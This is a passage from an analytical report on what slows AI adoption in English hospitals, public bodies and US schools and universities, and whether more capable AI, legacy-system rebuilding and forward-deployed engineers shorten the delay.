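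NHS England's central team also made the work easier by giving networks a template for describing what they wanted to buy and meeting them every week. More experienced networks shared their procurement questions. *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG in Civil Service World, presents the fund as a success because NHS England designed it from the start for everyday clinical use rather than small trials. The fund has a good claim to be a success in organisational adoption, since by mid-2026 the tools were available in half of England's trusts and had supported the assessment of more than four million patients, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026).

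### Whether adoption helped patients

The results in daily use were mixed. In the second phase, Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) found that, where this could be measured, the AI prioritised about 90% of images that raised a high suspicion of cancer. Staff liked having the AI as a second check. But after introducing it, some trusts followed up more patients and others fewer, and the researchers could not establish why. Costs were slightly lower than before, and the improvement in patients' health was negligible.

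The tools saved little work partly because staff had to read each scan themselves before looking at the AI's assessment, and their own judgement took precedence. This rule guards against clinicians simply accepting the AI's answer, but it also prevents the AI from shortening the reading. The AI can only reorder the queue and offer a check afterwards.

University College London Hospitals, or UCLH (2026), describes a randomised trial at five trusts that compared chest X-rays with and without AI prioritisation. Researchers analysed 93,326 X-rays, and 558 of the patients had lung cancer. With AI, the median time for a radiologist to report on an X-ray fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

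The 13 hours saved were about 1% of the 46-day wait, so even if every later step had started that much sooner, the typical patient would have had a diagnosis only half a day earlier. Most of the wait came from telling the patient, booking a CT scan, finding a clinic appointment and holding a meeting of specialists. With or without AI, the hospitals routinely missed the national standard of a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. The trial's leaders want hospitals to redesign these steps so that a suspicious X-ray automatically triggers the next ones, in line with the reorganisation view, but the trial did not test such a redesign.

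In June 2026, less than three months after the trial appeared, the government announced £20 million to extend the tools to every trust in England by 2029. It has used a different comparison. Digital Health cites early data in which radiologists took an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. Those data compare two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, and some hospitals had already reduced their backlogs through other changes before they started using the AI.

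In the trial's paper, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays requested by family doctors. It is less clear whether hospitals should use AI as a second reader. The AI's and radiologist's readings differed on 30% of X-rays, and experts who reviewed these found something that needed action in about a quarter. In 53 patients with cancer, the AI had flagged an X-ray on which the radiologist reported nothing abnormal, and these patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. Some might have been diagnosed sooner if somebody had acted on the flag. But a busy department would need staff to carry out these expert reviews, about four for each useful finding.

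### The same barriers in other countries

Other governments describe much the same problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed 200 government uses of AI in 2025. It found that governments were behind private firms in adopting AI, and that skills shortages, old systems, poor data sharing and outdated rules made it hard to turn pilots into wider use.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in July 2025 that 11 agencies had increased their uses of generative AI from 32 to 282 in a year. Officials still had difficulty complying with federal rules and obtaining enough technical resources and money. In a separate report that month, the office noted that about 80% of federal IT spending goes on running and maintaining existing systems, which leaves about a fifth for everything new, including replacements for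 those systems.

The American figures suggest that these barriers do not prevent agencies from starting to use AI. The barriers probably have more effect on how far each use spreads, but the figures only count uses and do not measure their spread. The British and American auditors also rely heavily on what officials tell them, and officials may find it easier to blame old technology than their colleagues.

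### What is particular to public bodies

Public bodies, like private firms, can have old systems and too few programmers. They also work under rules and incentives that most firms do not face, and these affect how quickly they can adopt AI.

Procurement law is one reason adoption has been slow. A manager at a private firm could try a supplier's tool in the morning and buy it in the afternoon. A public office making a large purchase normally has to advertise it, score the bids against published criteria and justify its choice to the losing bidders. In the UK, a losing bidder who goes to court quickly enough automatically blocks the contract until the matter is resolved. These rules protect taxpayers from waste and favouritism, but they suit products that stay the same. By the time an office has specified, chosen and installed an AI tool, the supplier may have replaced the model it runs on.

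Public bodies also have to explain their decisions. Someone who loses a benefit can appeal or ask a court to review the decision, and the office must give its real reasons. A language model can write a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with those reasons. British data protection law also lets people contest a significant decision made by a computer alone and have a person reconsider it. Departments have been slow to tell the public how they use AI. By January 2025 they had published only a handful of records on the government's website for algorithm-assisted decisions, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025).

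When budgets are separate, one organisation may pay for AI while another benefits or takes on extra work. If an X-ray tool flags more patients, the radiology department pays for the tool, the scanning department needs more CT appointments, and any savings from earlier treatment may appear years later in another budget. The hospital can gain little from the tool even when each manager makes sensible decisions for their own budget.

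Data sharing has legal limits as well as technical ones. A tax office cannot pass its records to a benefits office just because an AI tool would work better with both sets. It needs a legal basis, and often an agreement on who may see the records and for how long. There is good reason for these limits, because people have to give the state information they would not choose to give a company. But the limits can prevent an AI agent from finishing a task that involves two departments, even if both have modern systems.

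Finally, a ministry that adopts AI slowly will not lose its work to a competitor. Some new technologies spread partly because young firms use them well and take customers from older firms, but nobody can open a rival passport office. Public managers do face political pressure, but it tends to favour things that ministers can announce, and licences are easier to announce than repairs to a database. Digital Health reports that NHS England is rolling out Copilot to 505,000 staff, although none of the government's three evaluations measured whether it raises output.

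It is easy to overstate how much a lack of competition slows adoption. About half of large British firms reported no use of AI, even though they have competitors. Public bodies are not always slow, either. The hospital programme, which had central funding and a single purpose, missed its deadlines but had AI working in 65% of its trusts within two years of launch.

### Whether caution protects the public

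Mistakes in a benefits system or a cancer clinic can do lasting harm, and the people who use these services usually cannot go elsewhere. It is therefore reasonable for public bodies to ask for more evidence than most firms do.

The hospital programme supports this argument. When NHS England launched it, there was very little research on AI in working radiology departments. In *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025) note that the body that advises the NHS on treatments had found gaps in the evidence on time savings, harmful effects and performance in different groups of patients. The later trial did not find that prioritisation made diagnosis faster, so a trust that waited for the trial before paying for that feature lost little. One trust that had already adopted a tool had to stop using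 it when the supplier went bankrupt.

Waiting can also harm people, and it may have harmed the 53 patients whose cancers the AI flagged. A department that keeps an old system because replacing it is risky leaves people's data on insecure technology. Caution about AI is no reason to delay replacing the system, because doing so would be worthwhile even if the department never used AI.

How much the public gains from a delay depends on what staff do during it. Some hospitals tested the tool on old scans and then ran it in "shadow mode", analysing new scans without using the results for patients. This can reveal faults before they do harm. At one trust, a safety officer went through the risks with the project team during a long meeting, so the team got approval faster without skipping the check. Copying the same safety information into another trust's form, or waiting weeks for a committee to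 meet, takes time but probably adds very little protection.

Hospitals were not cautious enough about checking AI tools after they went live, when checks matter most. The Nuffield Trust's researchers were surprised that many hospital trusts were so poorly equipped to monitor the effects of AI, and that this had apparently not influenced which trusts received funding. The programme started late and still left some hospitals unable to tell how well their tools were working.

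## What has slowed adoption in schools and universities

In the English hospitals, a central body paid for AI and then waited for staff to use it. In American schools, students and teachers started using chatbots on their own, and school districts, the local bodies that run public schools, have been adding training and rules since.

### Use first, then training, then policy

The research organisation RAND has surveyed American schools about AI since 2023. RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* reports that 18% of teachers used AI for teaching in autumn 2023. RAND found that a quarter of English, maths and science teachers did so in the 2023–24 school year. By spring 2025 the figure was 53%, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025).

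Training came more slowly. RAND found that 23% of US school districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2023 and 48% by autumn 2024, according to Education Week (2025). Policy lagged further behind. In 2025, 54% of students used AI, but only 45% of principals reported a policy on it and 35% of district leaders said they trained students, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). This order was partly deliberate. In interviews for RAND (2024), district leaders said they had focused more on getting teachers to use AI than on rules for students, because AI could make teachers' jobs easier.

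K-12 Dive reports that the share of high-school students using AI for homework rose from 49% to 63% in RAND's surveys, the latest of which was in December 2025. But only about one in three middle and high school students knew of a schoolwide rule on this.

Among teachers, it is less clear whether training or use came first. A district can report that it has trained its teachers even if few of them attended, so Education Week's surveys of teachers are a better guide. They show that 34% of teachers used AI in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*). About 30% had received some training by spring 2024, 43% by that autumn and 50% by autumn 2025. Use and training were about level in 2024, but use then grew faster, and by mid-2025 at least one teacher in ten must have been using AI without any training.

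Teachers' use of AI has since levelled off, holding steady over the year to November 2026, according to Langreo's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026). Estimates of how many use it vary. The polling company Gallup found that 59% of educators used AI last year, according to Brenan's *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, found that 85% of teachers used it in the 2024–25 school year, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026).

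Meanwhile, training has continued to spread. Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, gives the results of Education Week's survey of 651 teachers in February and March 2026:

| AI training received | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 42% |
| The rest, probably a single session | 31% | 27% |
| Several sessions | 14% | 22% |
| Ongoing training | 5% | 9% |

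A lack of training does not seem to be the only thing keeping the remaining teachers from using AI, since the share who use it did not rise as training spread. Teachers who already used AI may be using it more, but the surveys would not show this because Education Week counts a teacher who uses AI "a little" the same as one who uses it every day. Some teachers are also not interested. In the early 2026 survey, 13% were not at all eager to learn about using AI in their teaching and another 24% were only slightly eager. Together, these teachers are about as numerous as those who do not use AI, though the surveys do not show whether they are the same people.

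WestEd's *What Teachers Want From AI* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which 54% of teachers named insufficient training as a major barrier to adoption. Fewer than a quarter had received formal training on generative AI from their school or district. *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (Klein, 2026) reports that most American teacher education programmes now offer some instruction on AI, so new teachers should arrive better prepared.

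The content of teacher training matters as much as how many teachers attend. Heubeck describes a Connecticut high school that began by showing teachers how to use AI to plan lessons, make schedules and write to parents. Its principal, Anthony Salutari, found it harder to move on to using AI in teaching itself. That step raises the mapping problem, which a short course on writing prompts does not solve.

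### Why districts report guidelines and teachers do not

Two surveys from early 2026 seem to contradict each other. *U.S. State of EdTech 2026*, by CoSN, a professional association of school technology leaders, found that 79% of districts had AI guidelines, up from 57% a year earlier. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that 82% of teachers had no formal guidance.

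| | CoSN | Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 607 district technology leaders, one per district | 2,069 public school teachers |
| How they were found | By email and through a public link | From a nationally representative panel |
| What counted | Any AI guideline, including a change to an existing policy | Written or official guidance on any of ten tasks in a teacher's work |
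| Result | 79% had guidelines, 21% had none | 18% had formal guidance, 48% only informal, 34% none |

Both results can be right, because the two surveys asked about different things. The most common guideline in CoSN's survey was a change to the district's acceptable use policy (56% of districts), followed by one on academic integrity (46%). Only 38% had written a new policy specifically for AI. If a district's only AI rule forbids students to hand in essays written by a chatbot, its technology leader can truthfully tell CoSN that the district has an AI guideline, while its teachers can truthfully tell Gallup that they have no guidance on using AI to make worksheets, mark work or tutor.

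CoSN's survey counts districts, while Gallup's counts teachers. About 69% of the districts in CoSN's survey had fewer than 6,000 students, and each counted as much as a district with 150,000 students. District leaders who had already dealt with AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about technology.

These differences probably do not explain the whole gap. Even the share of districts with a new AI policy (38%) is about twice the share of teachers who report formal guidance (18%). Some policies presumably never reached teachers, or were too general for them to recognise as guidance on their work. Surveying technology leaders and teachers in the same districts would show how often this happens.

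Schools without an AI policy are often waiting for guidance from someone else. In *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026), an assistant principal in Illinois says his district would rather wait for the state than write a full policy and have to redo it. Illinois had not yet published guidance, although 36 state-level education departments had. Joseph South of ISTE+ASCD, which trains teachers, says state guidance tends to be too broad, so districts still have to adapt it for their staff. School leaders told him they had little time to figure out AI because they were also dealing with weak results, students' mental health and staff shortages.

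In CoSN's survey, 69% of technology leaders wanted non-binding state guidance on AI tools for teaching, but only a small minority wanted formal requirements on any AI topic. One respondent feared that the state would order changes without paying for them.

The guidance teachers receive often leaves them to decide whether to use AI. Most teachers with guidance on a task told Gallup that it neither encouraged nor discouraged AI. Formal guidance was more positive. For making student materials, 69% of teachers with formal guidance said it encouraged them to use AI, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. In Denmark, workers used chatbots much more when their employers encouraged it, but Gallup's American survey does not show whether schools' encouragement has the same effect.

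### Richer and poorer schools

CoSN reports that almost every American school district now provides a device for each student. Rich and poor districts differ more in the support they can give their staff than in equipment. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers in AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones, according to K-12 Dive. RAND expected the gap to persist, based on districts' stated plans. In the 2023–24 school year, 25% of principals in the richest schools reported AI guidance, compared with 13% in the poorest.

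Even well-equipped school districts are short of people who can help teachers use the technology. In CoSN's survey, 66% of districts had enough staff for core technical work such as running networks, but 58% had too few to support technology in teaching. Districts were also doing little to connect AI to their records. Although 70% had a programme to train teaching staff in generative AI, only 7% were preparing their access-control systems, and the same share were preparing their data storage.

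In many other countries, schools lack the equipment itself. UNESCO's 2023 Global Education Monitoring Report, *Technology in Education*, found that only 40% of primary schools and 65% of upper secondary schools worldwide had an internet connection. About half of countries had standards for teachers' digital skills.

Teachers whose schools have no internet connection can sometimes use their own phones instead. Björkegren and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who could use an AI chatbot through WhatsApp. They sent it 40,350 questions over 17 months, about five per teacher each month. Mobile data is expensive there, and loading an average web search result used about 3,100 times as much data as receiving an AI reply. Even counting the cost of running the AI, the chatbot was 87% cheaper than searching the web. Other teachers, who did not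 know which answers came from the AI, rated its answers as more relevant, helpful and correct than the search results.

A cheap text service can therefore help teachers where the ordinary web costs too much, although the study measured questions and answers, not what children learned. Teachers use the service individually, mainly outside the classroom, and it gives students no devices. To build AI into lessons, a school in Sierra Leone would still need reliable electricity, an internet connection and equipment for the class.

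### Barriers at a British university

Universities usually have good networks and many technically skilled staff, so other barriers to adoption are easier to see there. In June and July 2025, Yang, Öge and colleagues surveyed 148 academics and 124 professional services staff, such as administrators, for *Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (2026). All 272 worked at one university in the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive British universities, and 72 worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

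Each person chose the three most important barriers from a list of eleven, which the researchers had sorted into four kinds:

| Kind of barrier | Options on the list |
|---|---|
| Institutional | No guidance or policy; technical difficulties or lack of support; no funding for or access to suitable tools |
| Individual | Limited knowledge or training; no time; doubt that AI improves learning |
| Ethical | Academic integrity; bias, privacy or surveillance; AI replacing human elements of teaching |
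| Cultural | Resistance from colleagues or the institution; preference for traditional teaching |

Academics most often chose ethical barriers, especially outside STEM. Professional staff more often chose institutional and individual ones. The researchers expressed the difference as an odds ratio, with cultural barriers as the point of comparison:

odds ratio = (professional staff's institutional choices ÷ their cultural choices) ÷ (academics' institutional choices ÷ their cultural choices) ≈ 2.2

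The odds of choosing an institutional barrier rather than a cultural one were about 2.2 times as high for professional staff as for academics, and about 2.6 times as high for STEM staff as for other staff.

The comparison with cultural barriers is awkward because one of the two cultural options, a preference for traditional teaching methods, hardly applies to people who do not teach. If professional staff chose cultural barriers less often for this reason, the ratio would be higher even if they met no more institutional barriers than academics did. However, a separate model that did not use cultural barriers as the baseline also linked professional roles with more institutional barriers, though it fitted the data only moderately well.

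Job role and discipline explained only a few per cent of the variation in the kinds of barrier people chose. The sample was small and voluntary, so the results may not apply to other universities.

Staff with a more positive view of AI named more institutional barriers and fewer ethical ones, probably because it is the people who want to use AI who find out that the university will not buy a licence. Similarly, in the British business surveys, the barriers depended on how far a business had got in adopting AI.

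Staff described the institutional barriers more precisely in written comments, which the researchers used AI to group by similarity. In one group of 20 comments, staff complained that Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool the university authorised, and some considered it worse than ChatGPT or Claude. In another group of 11, staff reported missing licences and slow approval of tools, and in a group of nine, they did not know what the rules allowed. In the largest group, with 21 comments, staff opposed bringing AI into teaching at all, which a better licence would not change.

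### Buying a chatbot for a whole university

California State University, a public system with more than 20 campuses, addressed the licence barrier directly. In February 2025 it announced that it would give ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. The contract cost about $17 million for 18 months, or roughly $32 per person. That is less than $2 a month, a small fraction of the list price of an office AI licence.

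The purchase came during budget cuts across the system, and some academics publicly objected to paying for a chatbot while campuses were cutting courses and jobs. The university offered training, but lecturers still decided whether students could use AI in their courses. The contract could therefore give half a million people equal access without changing any exams.

### What a school would have to change

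A teacher can plan lessons with AI without asking anyone, but changing how students learn involves the rest of the school. Similarly, the office workers in the Copilot trial could change how they handled email but not their meetings.

Assessment is the most urgent case, because a chatbot can write a take-home essay. A teacher could replace one essay with a ten-minute conversation in which each student explains a draft, which would show the student's thinking as well as the result. Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD wants training to help teachers assess both. But for a teacher with five classes of 25 students, one round of conversations would take about 21 hours. If AI saves that teacher an hour of planning a week, this is more than half the time saved in a school year.

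Holding the conversations in class would take five 50-minute lessons from each group, and someone would have to supervise the other 24 students. The school would need longer periods, a second adult in the room or a different timetable. A handwritten essay in class takes only one lesson, but it does not test whether students can research a subject and revise their work over several weeks.

A school that wants to teach students how to check a chatbot's claims must teach less of something else. A single school often cannot make that choice because the state sets the standards and the tests. If students are still tested on the traditional essay, a teacher who stops teaching it puts them at a disadvantage.

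Finally, teachers need paid time to redesign all this. Unlike office staff, they can't put off their work to attend a course, so the school has to hire a substitute or pay them for extra hours. At a hypothetical rate of $50 an hour, giving 1,000 teachers 12 hours each would cost a district $600,000, and 12 hours is still less than one teacher's 21 hours of conversations. Education Week (2025) quotes a specialist who argues that schools should include AI in their regular training so that hesitant and busy teachers can get paid to attend.

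### The precedent of classroom computers

Schools have bought promising technology before and then made little use of it in class. The education historian Larry Cuban studied Silicon Valley schools in the late 1990s for his book *Oversold and Underused* (2001). The schools had plenty of computers, and many teachers used them to prepare lessons, but most teachers used them in class only occasionally or never. Those who did mostly went on teaching as before.

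Cuban attributed this to teachers' working conditions rather than fear of technology. High-school teachers saw many students in short periods, had to cover a set curriculum and prepare students for tests, and had little time to plan lessons together. The machines also broke down, and help was slow to arrive. Under these conditions, it made sense for teachers to prepare worksheets on a computer at home but not to use one in a 50-minute lesson.

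Gallup found that schools encourage AI most for work such as preparing lessons and adapting materials, and less for tutoring. School timetables and tests have changed little, and most districts still lack people to support technology in teaching. If Cuban's explanation is right, AI will remain mainly a tool for preparation until schools change those conditions. He would also have expected teachers' use to level off, as it has.

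The comparison with classroom computers does not hold for students. In the schools Cuban studied, a computer had little effect on a lesson unless the teacher switched it on, so teachers could ignore it and teach as before. Most high-school students now use chatbots, which affect homework whether or not the teacher uses AI. Teachers who change nothing are left marking essays that they cannot be sure students wrote. This puts pressure on schools to change assessment, which classroom computers never did, though schools may respond by returning to pen and paper instead of adopting AI.

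AI also needs less new equipment than computers did, at least in the United States, where students already have devices. If teaching there still changes little, a shortage of devices is unlikely to be the reason.

### Slow adoption or justified doubt

Calling classroom computers "underused" assumes that more use would have been better, and Cuban doubted that the spending on them had been worthwhile. Many educators have similar doubts about AI. In an Education Week survey in summer 2025, 47% expected it to have a negative effect on teaching and learning over the next five years, and 43% expected a positive one. A teacher who keeps AI out of class because they expect it to harm learning is not held back by a lack of money or know-how.

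The research gives such teachers some support. Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a March 2026 review that found only 20 strong studies of cause and effect among more than 800 papers on AI in schools. Results were mixed when students used AI and more promising when educators did. Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* adds that none of the high-quality studies tested tools for students in American schools, and that most measured short-term performance on a task rather than lasting knowledge. The collection the review drew on had grown to 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026.

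An experiment in a Turkish high school shows why short-term performance can mislead. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice and others a version that offered hints instead of answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on an exam taken without the chatbot. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the loss in the exam, but it did not raise exam scores above those of students without AI.

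Schools assign essays so that students learn to write and think, and a tool that produces the essay for them can defeat that purpose. This matters less in an office, where the goal is usually the finished document. K-12 Dive reports that in December 2025, more secondary students said using AI for schoolwork can harm their critical thinking than had said so ten months earlier.

These doubts concern students' use of AI far more than teachers' preparation. Of the educators who used AI last year, 64% told Gallup that it freed time for the parts of the job that mattered most to them. People often misjudge how much time they save, but when AI drafts a worksheet and a teacher checks it, the student still has to do the thinking. Where teachers want to use AI for such work but lack training, clear rules or a suitable licence, the delay is a real failure of adoption. A school that helps them with this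 but keeps chatbots out of essay writing would be following the best evidence so far, even though it would look like a shallow adopter in most surveys.

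## Whether more capable AI shortens the delay

In 2026 AI models improved much faster than organisations changed. More businesses used AI than a year earlier, but few used it extensively. Patel would expect this because no model had yet met an employee's standard in Epoch's tests. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it because organisations change slowly however good the models are. Since both explanations fit these overall trends, it is more useful to check whether better AI is removing the obstacles it ought to remove.

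### Agents that use old software as a clerk does

An agent that can read a screen, click and type does not need an API to work with a legacy system. In the letter office, it could log in to the case system, find the sender's record, check whether the office had already paid a refund and enter the reply. The clerks would no longer have to copy records into a chatbot.

Such an agent is hard to make reliable because it has to get many steps right in a row. If a case takes 20 steps and the agent makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of steps, it completes only about 82% of cases (0.99^20) without a mistake. To complete 99% of cases correctly, it has to get about 99.95% of steps right. Models are improving at handling unfamiliar screens, as GPT-6 Astra's results in the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest, but mistakes in real cases can have consequences that mistakes in a game do not, such as sending a customer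 the wrong refund.

The agent would also need the same access controls and tidy records as any other AI tool. The case for having agents operate old software is based on what they can do in principle rather than on a deployment with known costs and results, so it is unclear how much old software they already run.

### Rebuilding old systems

Organisations can also use AI to replace old systems, as the Canadian province of Alberta has done. *They Said It Would Cost $54 Million. We Said “No Thanks”*, by Alberta's technology minister, Glubish, describes two systems at the Ministry of Infrastructure that an outside supplier would have replaced over four years, with C$19 million due up front. Instead, a small team built the replacements with AI and released updates every two weeks. 643 public employees now use the two new systems.

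In the Government of Alberta's *Alberta and Quebec join forces to put AI to work* (2026), Glubish, describing his own ministry's success, says Alberta builds applications for up to 95% less. At that maximum saving, the two systems would have cost about C$2.7 million. But if C$19 million of the C$54 million was due up front, about C$35 million would have come later, and some of that was presumably for running and supporting the systems, which Alberta's own team will also have to do. A fair comparison would include those costs over the same number of years, as well as the cost of developing the team's AI tools.

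Alberta has also used AI to survey the rest of its software. HTN's *Government of Alberta uses Claude AI* (2026) reports that around 50 agents, running on Anthropic's Claude models, took 20 hours to examine 466 million lines of code from 1,280 applications across all 27 ministries. Most of the code had never had a systematic security review. Replacing the applications will take much longer. One ministry still runs 185 legacy applications, and when Anthropic published a case study of the work, the province was only planning to have Claude analyse them.

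To prepare for the rebuilding, Alberta's technology ministry spent 18 months building tools to document and convert old systems, according to the provincial government's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI* (2026). The title of a consultancy's article about Alberta, Public Digital's *Seven years to an overnight success* (2026), suggests a longer history. The same ministry is responsible for the technology of all provincial departments (Hemmadi, *Alberta government uses Claude to check its code*, 2026). In Britain, by contrast, MPs doubted that the digital centre of government had enough leverage over departments. Better AI may have made it cheaper for Alberta to rebuild its systems, but the province already had someone with the authority to order the work.

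Other organisations report similar gains in less detail. Smith's *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation has cut software development from 18 months to 18 weeks. IBM reports in *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) that a Croatian public IT provider used an AI tool, which IBM sells, to document programs from the early 1990s ten times faster than before. Few people understood these programs, and the provider's operators confirmed that the new documents were accurate. The network equipment maker Cisco plans to replace nearly all its legacy code within two years and has given an engineer an unlimited AI budget to do it, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026).

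Many payment and government systems are written in COBOL, an old programming language for business data. OpenAI's newest models handle COBOL much better than earlier ones did, but translating the code is only part of replacing these systems. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, argues that the real test is whether the new program keeps the old one's business rules, exact arithmetic and behaviour in daily use. Suppose a benefits program drops fractions of a penny, as the law requires, and its replacement rounds to the nearest penny. Over a million payments, the error totals only about £5,000, but roughly half the payments are wrong. The usual way to find such differences is to run both programs on the same cases, and someone who knows the rules then has to decide which result is right.

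Nordqvist (2026) writes in *COBOL still runs critical business systems* that these business rules and the links to other systems are also why COBOL has lasted so long. Nordqvist sees the market moving towards gradual renewal rather than wholesale replacement. AI shortens the work of reading and writing code, which makes gradual renewal cheaper too.

All these cases involve rewriting programs, so success in them is weak evidence that AI can safely clean the records those programs hold. To clean records, a model has to determine whether two similar names belong to the same person, and a wrong merger could send one person's debt letter to another.

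### Tools that need less skill

Better AI could also make up for a shortage of programmers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model inferred each user's occupation from the session and rated how well the user understood the task. It also judged whether the session succeeded and whether there was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests.

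| Group | Sessions with verified success |
|---|---|
| Software occupations, when writing code | 34% |
| Other occupations, when writing code | 29% |
| Novices in the subject, all sessions | 15% |
| Intermediate to expert users, all sessions | 28–33% |

The first two rows suggest that non-programmers can now do much of the work that once required a programmer. The last two suggest that they still need to know their subject. The expertise figures compare sessions with the same kind of task, value and month, so they do not simply reflect experts choosing easier work. Users also made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A clerk who knows the refund rules could therefore build a tool to sort the post, but would first have to recognise that this was worth automating, which is the mapping problem again.

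The users had chosen Claude Code, so they were probably more confident with technology than their colleagues. Better models raised the success rate for both software and other occupations over the seven months, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same, so a programming background remained as useful as before. Anthropic could not observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

### New firms built around AI

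If established organisations cannot adapt, new ones might take their customers, much as new factories made better use of electric motors than old ones did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of one with 1,000. If wages were equal, such a firm could offer the same service with a tenth of the payroll and undercut older rivals.

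A new firm has no old routines, but it still has to deal with its customers' systems. Suppose a new contractor offers to answer the letter office's post at half the price. It could win the work, but the ministry would first have to hold a tender, give the contractor access to its records and accept responsibility for the replies. The contractor would therefore face most of the obstacles that delayed the office.

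The start-up experiment did not measure whether new firms took their customers from older ones. Anthropic's figure of 1,000 is a forecast and does not describe any particular company. It is therefore unclear whether AI-based firms are displacing slower ones, and finding out would require data on market shares and closures in each industry.

### The fastest adopter

Anthropic shows how far adoption can go when few of these obstacles are present. According to the company's stock market filing, Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, a figure also covered in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude also leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development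 inside frontier labs* gives that figure for August, up from under 1% in February. The company's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work.

The gains look smaller when Anthropic measures something closer to finished work. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In August it did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The three figures cover different work and different months, but they shrink as the gains from coding tools on GitHub did. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a guess in October 2025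 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

Checking has become one of the limits. Anthropic reports that human review of code is a new bottleneck, and explains it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose AI makes some tasks ten times faster, and those tasks are 80% of the work at a software company but 20% at a council. The company gets through its work about 3.6 times as fast, and the council about 1.2 times as fast. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the council could not work more than 1.25 times as fast, because its staff spend the rest of their time on things like visiting families, repairing roads and hearing objections to new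 buildings.

Anthropic differs from a council or a school in other ways that matter at least as much. Its staff build the model, so they know what it can do and can use new versions before customers. The company was founded in 2021, so it has no decades-old records system. Automated tests catch many mistakes in its code, and engineers can reverse a bad change, whereas a council that wrongly refuses someone housing may not be able to undo the harm. Anthropic can also change its review rules without a new law or a tender.

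Anthropic also has far more money than a school. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at about $131 billion and describes automating AI research as its core business plan. A school that spends heavily on AI has to take the money from teaching. Anthropic's rapid adoption shows that the models were good enough for a great deal of programming and research by the summer of 2026, but not how quickly a school with the same models would change.

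### What AI companies spend on installation

AI companies now employ forward-deployed engineers, software engineers who work inside a customer's organisation and build the supplier's product into its systems. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) traces the job to the data company Palantir and cites figures from the jobs site Indeed that show advertisements for it rising by more than 800% in nine months of 2025. The largest ventures of this kind followed in 2026.

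| Venture | Money | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deployment Company | Over $4 billion of initial investment | About 150 from its first acquisition; hundreds after a second |
| Ode, backed by Anthropic and investment firms | Part of a $1.5 billion joint venture | About 160 |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $1 billion | Thousands planned |

OpenAI (2026) announced its deployment company in May with 19 investment, consulting and systems firms. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) covers the company's second acquisition, in July. The figures for Ode come from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who cites the Wall Street Journal. Those for AWS come from TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*. Microsoft introduced a similar business two days after AWS, according to *The Forward-Deployed Engineer Gap*, a blog post by Convective, which sells the same kind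 of help.

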